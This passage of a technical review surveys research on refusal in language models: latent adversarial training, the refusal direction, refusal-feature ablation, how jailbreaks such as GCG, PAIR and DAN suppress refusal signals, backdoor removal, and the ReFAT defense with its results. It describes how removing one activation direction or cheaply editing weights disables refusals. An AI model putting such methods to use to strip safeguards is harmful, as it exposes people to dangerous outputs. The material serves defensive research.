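### Does the target matter?

The untargeted results in the first table suggest that it does. An untargeted adversary only has to stop the model from writing its refusal, so it succeeds even if the model writes nonsense. After Llama-3 was trained against this adversary, 37.5% of prefilling attacks still succeeded, compared with 6.8% after targeted training and 13.5% after refusal training with no adversary. For GCG attacks, the success rates were 7.6%, 0.9% and 3.9%, respectively.

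A plausible explanation is that the untargeted adversary rarely puts the model in a state where it is about to write a harmful answer or has already begun one. Prefilling creates that state, and a model trained mostly to recover from confusion may not have learned to recover from it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this explanation. The untargeted version also preserved general ability better, scoring 63.6% on MMLU against 61.3% for the targeted version, so some of the targeted version's extra robustness may come from a stronger intervention overall.

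### Backdoors and unlearning

The same adversary also helped remove backdoors and dangerous knowledge from models. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors that made them helpful with harmful requests, and trained them without knowing the triggers. Preference training (DPO) alone left four of the five clearly harmful when the trigger appeared, while DPO with LAT brought all five to a roughly neutral or positive safety score. LAT also made the removal of dangerous knowledge, called unlearning, more durable, but retraining on just two examples still recovered 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% without LAT.

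### Why LAT is hard to tune

Both LAT papers report that the method takes some effort to get right. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than perturbing inputs and very sensitive to the choice of layer. Their best results on language models came from early layers (layer 3 of 24 and layer 4 of 32), whereas Sheshadri and colleagues chose layers spread through the network. The dataset and the perturbation size $\epsilon$ also made a large difference, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to search for a suitable $\epsilon$ in every experiment. Training could become unstable without interleaved training on ordinary data and special handling of numerical errors, and an attempt to combine LAT with R2D2 was unstable even with these measures. No model in either paper had more than 10 billion parameters.

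Part of the difficulty is that $\epsilon$ has no obvious meaning, because nobody can look at a perturbed activation and check that it still represents the same thing, as they could with an image. Limiting the perturbation's length also treats every direction alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that corrects for this and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar correction in an experiment on unlearning the Harry Potter books, where it made the unlearning weaker but did less damage to general ability. In both cases the adversary still had to find a harmful direction from scratch for every prompt, by gradient descent in a space with thousands of dimensions.

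## The refusal direction and what jailbreaks do to it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a model's activations that plays a large role in refusal. Anyone with access to the activations can compute this direction from a few hundred prompts, without gradients.

### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

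They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat template adds after the instruction. At these positions the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. For every layer $l$ and template position $i$, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

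$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

This difference-in-means vector points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Computing one at each layer and template token gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five template tokens. The refusal direction $r$ is the candidate that, on a small validation set, best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behavior as little as possible. $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1.

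### What adding and removing it does

Arditi and colleagues added the direction by replacing $h$ with $h + r$ at every token position, but only in the layer that $r$ came from. The models then refused harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

To remove it, they subtracted the component of $h$ that lies along $\hat{r}$, at every layer and every position:

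$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$$

With this change, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. A one-time edit of the weights that prevents every layer from writing along $\hat{r}$ can have the same effect. The edit cost less than $5 of computation for a 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives ASRs in percent for edited models on 159 HarmBench behaviors, with and without the default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation).

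| Model | Original model | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama-2 rows are an early sign that refusal depends on more than the refusal direction. The edited models still refused most requests when given Llama-2's system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

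The edit did little other damage. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU and on science and arithmetic tests changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are similar to ones that models refuse.

Newer models behave similarly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracted the direction again and found that removing it lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts and adding it raised the rate on harmless ones. In the same paper's tests on hazardous knowledge, removing the direction made refusals less likely when the model had to write an answer, but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter when the questions were multiple-choice.

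Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, but the direction could equally represent harm or danger.

### Refusal-feature ablation

Yu and colleagues changed the recipe in two ways. They computed a separate direction for each layer, at the last token of the user's turn, from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. And instead of leaving the component along the direction at zero, they reset it to its average on harmless prompts:

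$$h'^{(l)} = h^{(l)} - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h^{(l)} + \bar{r}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \bar{r}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h^{(l)}(x)$$

This is refusal-feature ablation (RFA). Some papers, and some of Yu and colleagues' own training code, use the name for plain removal as well.

Take an activation with three components, $h = (3, 4, 2)$, and a unit direction $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The projection of $h$ onto the direction is

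$$\hat{r}^\top h = 0.6(3) + 0.8(4) + 0(2) = 5$$

Plain removal subtracts $5\hat{r} = (3, 4, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 0, 2)$. If harmless prompts have an average projection of 1, RFA then adds $1 \cdot \hat{r}$ and gives $(0.6, 0.8, 2)$. The third component, which is perpendicular to the direction, stays at 2 in both cases.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

Yu and colleagues added the last term because plain zeroing had noticeably harmed Llama-3-8B in their early experiments. Their plots showed that the projections of harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B do not center on zero. Setting the projection to zero therefore produces an activation that neither harmful nor harmless prompts normally produce, and the later layers may process it badly. In gemma-2b, one of the models Arditi and colleagues had used, harmless projections are much closer to zero, so zeroing and resetting to the harmless average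 are nearly equivalent.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Arditi and colleagues also edited Llama-3 8B by plain zeroing, and its benchmark scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original model's scores. They used one carefully selected direction at all layers, whereas Yu and colleagues used a different direction at each layer. This difference may matter as much as the location of zero.

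The general point has independent support. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that refusal depends on how far an activation lies from a reference point along the direction, and that nothing makes the origin the right reference. (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant.) Their intervention is

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h + \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \mu_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha r$$

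where $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average harmless activation. With $\alpha = 0$ this is RFA. With $\alpha = 1$ it sets the projection to the harmful average. The clearest case for the correction came from a recurrent network, an RWKV model, which wrote strings of random characters after plain zeroing but fluent text when Marshall and colleagues restored the harmless average. Their account still has a single direction, so it refines the original claim and does not compete with it.

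### Do jailbreaks suppress the direction?

If removing the refusal direction disables refusal, prompt-based jailbreaks might work by suppressing that direction through the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested this for one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with the adversarial suffix, with a random suffix of the same length, and with no suffix. The last token's activation had a high cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the random suffix and with no suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced the similarity to about the level of harmless instructions. It also shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to the direction from the instruction to the suffix.

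Yu and colleagues made a much broader claim, that suppressing the refusal direction is a mechanism shared by different kinds of jailbreak. They tested it on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with 400 harmful requests and four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates.

**Cosine similarity.** For each attack $\mathcal{A}$, they kept the prompts that had succeeded and computed the average shift that the attack causes at each layer:

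$$r_{\mathcal{A}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \Big( h^{(l)}(\mathcal{A}(x)) - h^{(l)}(x) \Big)$$

They then measured the cosine between this shift and $-r^{(l)}$. A cosine of 1 would mean that the attack moves activations exactly in the direction from harmful to harmless. As a baseline, they used the difference between two random halves of the pooled harmful and harmless prompts. All four attacks scored significantly above the baseline in all three models, and only the earliest layers showed no alignment.

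A cosine above chance is weak evidence here, because Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Even a cosine of 0.5 would mean that only a quarter of the squared length of the shift lies along the refusal direction. The averages also mix harmfulness with style, because the harmful prompts are mostly blunt commands and a jailbreak changes their wording too. The test shows that the attacks have a common component, but not that this component is why they succeed.

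**Restoration.** The second test intervenes. Yu and colleagues fed the successful jailbreaks to the models again and held the projection at the average $\bar{r}_{\text{orig}}$ that the original requests had produced before the attack:

$$h'^{(l)}(\mathcal{A}(x)) = h^{(l)}(\mathcal{A}(x)) - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h^{(l)}(\mathcal{A}(x)) + \bar{r}^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}$$

For example, a jailbreak might lower the projection onto the refusal direction from 5 to 1, and restoration would set it back to 5. The attack success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, fell sharply for all four attacks, and Yu and colleagues describe the attacks as effectively disabled.

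This is the best evidence of the three, but there is an obvious objection. Adding the direction makes models refuse even questions about yoga, so a large enough projection might block any jailbreak, including one that had worked by some other route. General ability scores help to answer this:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU restored | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.9 | 65.5 | 7.24 | 7.07 |
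| Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 58.1 | 7.02 | 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.0 | 51.8 | 6.60 | 6.74 |

The MMLU scores are weak evidence about refusal, but the MT-Bench scores would have fallen sharply if restoration made the models refuse everything. So restoration seems to block jailbreaks without making the models refuse in general, which fits the claim that the attacks had removed something the models needed in order to refuse. This is uncertain because Yu and colleagues label the restored models "RFA", the opposite intervention, in their table, although they write in the text that the scores come from restoration. They also did not count refusals on harmless prompts under restoration, or try restoring some other direction as a control.

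**Rank among random directions.** The third test asks whether RFA is close to the worst thing an adversary could do to the activations. Yu and colleagues scored safety by comparing the log-probabilities of a refusal $y_r$ and a compliant answer $y_c$. For each HarmBench request that a model normally refused, they added a vector to the residual stream across all layers and recorded the score. They did this 100 times, with 99 random vectors of length 1 and once with the unit refusal direction, and ranked the results by damage to safety. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst, while those from other layers did less well. (As printed, the formula adds the refusal direction, which should make the model safer. Presumably the experiment subtracted it.)

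Comparing RFA with random vectors does not show that it approximates the worst-case perturbation, because random vectors are very weak adversaries in a space this large. Suppose the safety score changes roughly linearly, with gradient $g$. The worst perturbation of length 1 lowers it by $\|g\|$. A random one changes it by about $\|g\|/64$, and the most damaging of 99 lowers it by about $\|g\|/25$. A direction whose cosine with the true worst case was only 0.05 would therefore usually rank first, despite doing a twentieth of the possible damage. A fair comparison would test the refusal direction against a gradient-based adversary like LAT's, with the same limit on length, but Yu and colleagues did not run one.

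*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later repeated the first kind of measurement and found that jailbreak prompts markedly lower the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. It too concluded that removing the direction simulates the worst case, but a drop in cosine similarity can't establish that either.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The refusal direction is computed by comparing average activations on harmful prompts that the model refuses with those on harmless prompts that it answers. Because harmfulness and refusal occur together in these prompts, the comparison can't show whether the direction encodes the model's judgment that a request is harmful or its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying cases where only one is present, such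 as harmful requests that the model accepts. Activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction at each position and found that adding either one to harmless prompts caused refusals. To tell the two directions apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

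A reader of a LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The research team replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes the output of refusal words, whose meaning depends on the context. This weakens the experiment's result for the refusal direction, since a direction that promotes words like "No" would leave the answer at "No" however the model judged the request. The result for the harmfulness direction holds up better, because that direction produced "Certainly", which a general push towards refusal would not explain.

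The refusal signal was generally low on jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high on some of them. Those attacks seem to have stopped the model from refusing without stopping it from detecting that the request was harmful.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern depends on the attack. They projected successful jailbreaks onto both directions at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two are nearly perpendicular.

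| Attack | How it disguises the request | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | asks the model to play a persona without rules | stays high | suppressed |
| PAIR | rewrites the request in innocuous terms | suppressed | stays high |
| CodeAttack | hides the request in a programming task | suppressed | suppressed |

Conflicting results on PAIR make it unclear whether all jailbreaks share one mechanism. Yu and colleagues report that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction and stops working when the direction is restored, but Chua and colleagues report that it succeeds while the refusal direction is active. The two groups may be measuring different things. Yu and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's turn and describe their feature as a predictor of how harmful the input is, so it may be closer to what Zhao and colleagues call harmfulness.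 In that case, both results could be right, and PAIR would be suppressing the model's recognition of harm. The two studies also use different models and layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are much more alike around layer 12 than in later layers, so how distinct they appear depends on the layer measured.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites conflicting findings. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks reduce the projection onto a harmfulness direction, while Zhao and colleagues found that the model's representation of harmfulness can survive a jailbreak. Most successful jailbreaks seem to weaken some safety signal in the prompt's activations, but the evidence that it is always the same signal is poor.

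Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Both signals were strong again while the model was writing harmful text in response to DAN or PAIR, and they were moderate even for CodeAttack, whose prompts had looked almost benign. The signals returned too late to stop the answer, as one would expect if safety training mainly shapes the opening words.

### One direction or several?

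Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to disable most refusals, but not whether removing a different one would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient descent to search for other directions. They looked for a vector whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests.

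They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every combination of them with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Training tests vectors from throughout the cone so that every direction in it, not just the $b_i$, controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had a low ASR, especially in small models.

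Perpendicular refusal directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the difference-in-means direction also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore set a stricter condition called representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once gradually raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction.

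Prompts can also target these directions. The team added an objective to GCG to suppress the first independent direction, and the resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that an attacker could exploit a direction that RFA does not affect, but not that ordinary attacks do so. The directions may also be less distinct than they look, because the team trained them all towards the same target answers, which it had generated using the difference-in-means direction.

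When a defense trains a model under RFA, the model has other signals it can use to refuse when the main one is missing, but an attacker can target those signals instead.

Work from 2026 mostly supports a compromise. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal, rather than how many would work. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for harmful requests, and adding up to four more brought little improvement. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, as Wollschläger and colleagues would predict.

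Refusals with another cause were harder to remove. When an instruction told the model to refuse every request, removing even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen became incoherent. Removing directions computed from harmful requests barely helped. Wang and colleagues used only 50 test prompts per condition, but the gap was large.

*Minionese* (2026) looked for a cone of directions that separates harmful from harmless prompts across many languages. The separation fell steeply after the first direction and was near zero by the third in the worst cases, so the paper calls cross-lingual refusal effectively one-dimensional. In the languages where the models were weakest, even the first direction barely separated the prompts. RFA has little to remove in those languages because the model barely represents the harm.

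Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that are too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. But at the strengths used in the main results, the model refused nearly every prompt, which left little room for the directions to differ in their effect on the refusal rate.

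On a shared set of prompts that each model had refused, removing the direction computed from general safety prompts stopped 14.1% of refusals in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B. These figures are surprisingly low compared with Arditi and colleagues' results, and they fit poorly with Joad and colleagues' own statement that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 69.5% and 81.1%, so how much of refusal one direction captures seems to depend heavily on which prompts go into the averages.

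## Refusal-feature adversarial training

In refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues use refusal-feature ablation (RFA) to remove the refusal direction while a model reads a harmful request, and train the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT updates the model much as LAT does, but instead of searching for a perturbation, it computes one by subtracting one average from another, and it uses the same direction for every harmful request in a batch.

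### The training procedure

Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals, and a batch of harmless requests paired with helpful answers.
2. On every fourth step, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests, and recompute the refusal direction $r^{(l)}$ at each layer $l$ from their average activations.
3. With probability $p_{\text{RFA}} = 0.5$, remove the direction from the activations of the harmful requests. A single random draw decides for the whole batch.
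4. Compute the loss on the refusals, add the loss on the helpful answers (where nothing is ever removed), and update the weights.

Written as a loss, with $H(x)$ for the activations of request $x$ and $R$ for the set of directions at all layers, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = -\,p_{\text{RFA}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H(x) - R)\big] - (1 - p_{\text{RFA}})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big]$$

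$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $y$ is a refusal in the first line and a helpful answer in the second. The loss has R2D2's toward term but no away term. ReFAT therefore needs no harmful answers, whereas R2D2, CAT and targeted LAT need one for every request.

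The directions have to be recomputed because training changes the activations, so a direction from the original model may soon be out of date. *Beyond Surface Alignment* nevertheless got better results from a single fixed direction. The estimates are rough because they are averages over only 32 prompts of each kind. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is about four times as large as with the 500 that Yu and colleagues used when they studied the direction.

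They chose the other settings by testing them on 40 requests. Of the four values they tried for $p_{\text{RFA}}$ (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), 0.5 gave the best balance between refusing plain harmful requests and refusing disguised ones. Training was most stable when they ablated the refusal feature in only the last 75% or 50% of the layers, and they chose 75% (layers 8 to 32 in Llama-3-8B). Training for more than one pass through the data raised the ASR.

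At deployment nothing is ablated. The trained model runs like any other, and each answer costs as much as before.

### The missing harmless average

In training, Yu and colleagues leave out the last step of RFA, the reset to the harmless average. They say the extra computation slowed training and barely improved the results. The slowdown is surprising, because step 2 already computes the average harmless activation, and projecting that onto $\hat{r}$ takes one dot product per layer.

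The omission is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that plain zeroing noticeably harmed Llama-3-8B. Zeroing may do less harm during training, since the weights can adapt to the unusual activations and half of the harmful batches are left unchanged.

The notation doesn't match the accompanying text, which describes removing the direction by projection. Read literally, $H(x) - R$ subtracts the whole difference between the two averages, which would move the average harmful activation exactly onto the average harmless one, with no reset needed. $H(x)$ is also defined as the activations of the last token only, so it is unclear whether the ablation covers the rest of the request. No public code exists to settle either point.

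### What the model can still use to refuse

Once the refusal direction is gone, the model must recognize harmful requests in some other way. A small example shows what is left. Suppose that an activation has two components, and that the averages for three kinds of prompt are

| Prompts | Original | Direction removed | Reset to harmless average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about hacking | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
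| Harmful, about drugs | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | not ablated in training | not ablated |

With equal numbers of hacking and drug prompts, the harmful average is (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (3, 0), or $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ at length 1. After ablation, both kinds of harmful prompt still differ from harmless ones in the second component, but these differences cancel out in the average. Ablation always removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at that layer, because they differ only along $r$. The model can still learn to refuse both kinds of request if a later layer responds to the size of the second component, whatever its sign.

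Training on ablated batches also can't restore refusal simply by strengthening the removed direction, $\hat{r}$. The gradient passes back through the ablation, which multiplies it by $I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top$ and deletes its component along $\hat{r}$, so the update has to build refusal on directions other than $\hat{r}$.

In the example, ablated harmful prompts have a first component of 0, while harmless prompts have 1. A model could therefore learn to refuse whenever that component is 0. This shortcut would reduce the training loss without helping against any real jailbreak. The reset would remove the shortcut. The evaluation used RFA with the reset, and the trained models resisted it far better than models without ablation training, so they must have learned more than the shortcut.

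### How Yu and colleagues tested it

The training set had 5,000 harmful requests from the data published with circuit breakers (a defense that disrupts harmful activations), 5,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, and 150 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

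The evaluation tested each model on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful instructions. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, human-written templates and RFA itself. Three fine-tuned judges scored the answers: the HarmBench classifier, Llama-Guard-2 and a small version of StrongREJECT. The reported ASR is the average of their verdicts, so it depends less on any one judge.

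Refusal training (RT) here uses the same data and loss with $p_{\text{RFA}} = 0$. For R2D2 and CAT, the team used the official code and default settings on the same requests, and added harmful answers from an uncensored model for the away terms. They report that even small changes to those defaults often did severe damage. They lacked the resources to train LAT, so they tested only the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. R2D2 had memory and stability problems on Gemma-7B, so that row is missing too.

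The table gives the ASR in percent. The "Direct" column covers only the HarmBench requests.

| Model | Direct | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| RT | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
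| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| RT | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| RT | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
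| CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

Comparing ReFAT with refusal training (RT) shows the effect of ablation most clearly, because the two methods differ only in that step. RT barely reduced GCG's success rate in any of the models, while ReFAT cut it by half in Llama-3-8B and by more than two-thirds in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. ReFAT also cut PAIR's success rate by at least half in all three. Ablation did not reliably help with direct requests, where ReFAT was much better than RT on Mistral-7B, about equal on Gemma-7B and slightly worse on Llama-3-8B.

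ReFAT had a lower ASR than R2D2 and CAT for PAIR and RFA on every model. For GCG, its advantage over CAT was small on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and CAT did better on Llama-3-8B. CAT achieved these results without using the refusal direction. ReFAT's main advantage over CAT may therefore be its speed, since ReFAT needs no backward passes for the adversary.

ReFAT also left models vulnerable to some attacks. AutoDAN still succeeded on 28.5% of requests to Mistral-7B, and RFA, the perturbation ReFAT trains on, succeeded on 10% to 21%.

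General ability hardly changed. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.98 and its MMLU score from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the other two models lost even less on MT-Bench. The LAT model scored 6.54 on MT-Bench and 63.8% on MMLU, so LAT seems to have reduced general ability more.

### ReFAT and LAT on Llama-3-8B

Yu and colleagues compare ReFAT with LAT only in the Llama-3 rows of their table, where neither method is clearly better. ReFAT had a lower attack success rate against PAIR (11.5%, compared with 20.7% for LAT), and LAT had a lower one against GCG (9.06%, compared with 13.3% for ReFAT). Out of 400 requests, PAIR succeeded roughly 46 times against ReFAT and 83 times against LAT, while GCG succeeded roughly 53 and 36 times. The PAIR gap is too large to be sampling error in the requests, while the GCG gap is borderline. The table has only one run per method, so neither comparison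 accounts for differences between training runs.

AutoDAN and the templates add little evidence about the defenses. LAT's lead on AutoDAN is about three requests. Both attacks are also weak tests of a defense, since they succeeded less often against the original Llama-3-8B than undisguised requests did, perhaps because the model had learned to recognize their style.

ReFAT's largest lead is on RFA (10.4% against 45.0%), but like R2D2 with GCG, it did best on the attack used in its training. The result is relevant to open models, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusal direction, but it is weak evidence about jailbreak prompts.

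The released LAT model was also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. ASRs also depend on the evaluation, and the same model's were far lower against PAIR and GCG in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests. Yu and colleagues used different requests and a panel of judges, and replaced the GPT-4 attacker in PAIR with the open model Mixtral-8x7B.

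### Does it have to be the refusal direction?

The gap between RT and ReFAT shows that the ablation helps, but not whether the choice of direction matters. The obvious control would be a model trained the same way with some other direction removed, but neither the main text nor the appendices include one. The paper uses random directions only in its analysis of how attacks work.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports such a control for models that are not being trained. Removing the refusal direction at every layer cut the refusal rate from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Since the refusal direction is clearly special at inference, one might expect training with a random direction removed to do no better than RT.

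A control that removes a random direction would be easy to beat, because a random direction carries so little of an activation that removing it hardly disturbs the model. A fairer control would add a random vector with the same length as the component that RFA removes, or remove a direction that matters for something else, such as the average difference between prompts about medicine and prompts about law. If ReFAT still did much better, we would have good reason to credit the refusal direction. If not, the benefit might come from training under any large disturbance.

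### Failures in other languages and in slang

When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B, it often still opened in the chatty tone that RFA produces in the original model, but it then declined or explained why the request was harmful. In one example, it began its answer to a question about identity theft with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and refused. Under RFA, the original model opened just as cheerfully but then gave the steps. This suggests that ReFAT can teach a model to recover from a bad opening, at least when the ablation caused that opening.

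They also published two successful GCG attacks, both on requests about hacking web servers. One suffix contained the word "italiano", and the model apologized in Italian for any offense and then supplied the code. The other asked for mundane speech, and the model explained the attack in slang, addressing the user as "bro". The researchers conclude that the model refuses less reliably in other languages and in colloquial English that is rare in its training data. They attribute this to computing the refusal direction with harmless Alpaca instructions, which look nothing like these contexts, and recommend using more varied prompts.

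That explanation has two problems. Their training procedure takes its harmless prompts from the training data, which came from UltraChat and XSTest, so Alpaca shaped the direction in their analysis but apparently not the one used in training. More importantly, a direction computed from English prompts seems to work well in other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) removed the English direction while models answered harmful requests in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and compliance rose to nearly 100% in all three. An earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), found that removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also caused refusals to collapse across languages.

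The exceptions are languages in which the model's safety training is already weak. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance with English requests only to 6%, and removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%. Italian is unlikely to be an exception for Llama-3-8B.

A more likely cause is the training requests. ReFAT forces the model to base its refusals on something other than the refusal direction, and if it learns to do this only from ordinary English requests, what it learns may not carry over to Italian or slang. In that case, better prompts for computing the direction would not be enough, and the harmful requests in the loss would also need to be more varied. Two examples are too few to establish the cause. GCG succeeded about 53 times against this model, and Yu and colleagues do not report how many of those answers were in another language or in slang.

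### A re-test with a different outcome

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared their own defense with six others, including ReFAT and LAT, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They focused on attackers who edit an open model's weights to remove refusal. Since ReFAT has no public code, they rebuilt it from the paper with the published settings but different training data, taking refusals from BeaverTails (a collection of harmful questions) and harmless examples from Alpaca.

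The next table shows the average harm score over the eight models. It is a StrongREJECT score between 0 and 1, not an ASR.

| Attack | Undefended | ReFAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusal direction | .455 | .643 | .436 |
| Remove it, with a correction for the harmless average | .462 | .563 | .043 |
| Remove several local directions | .418 | .518 | .139 |
| Heretic, a tool that tunes the removal automatically | .820 | .704 | .506 |
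| Prefilling | .339 | .503 | .003 |

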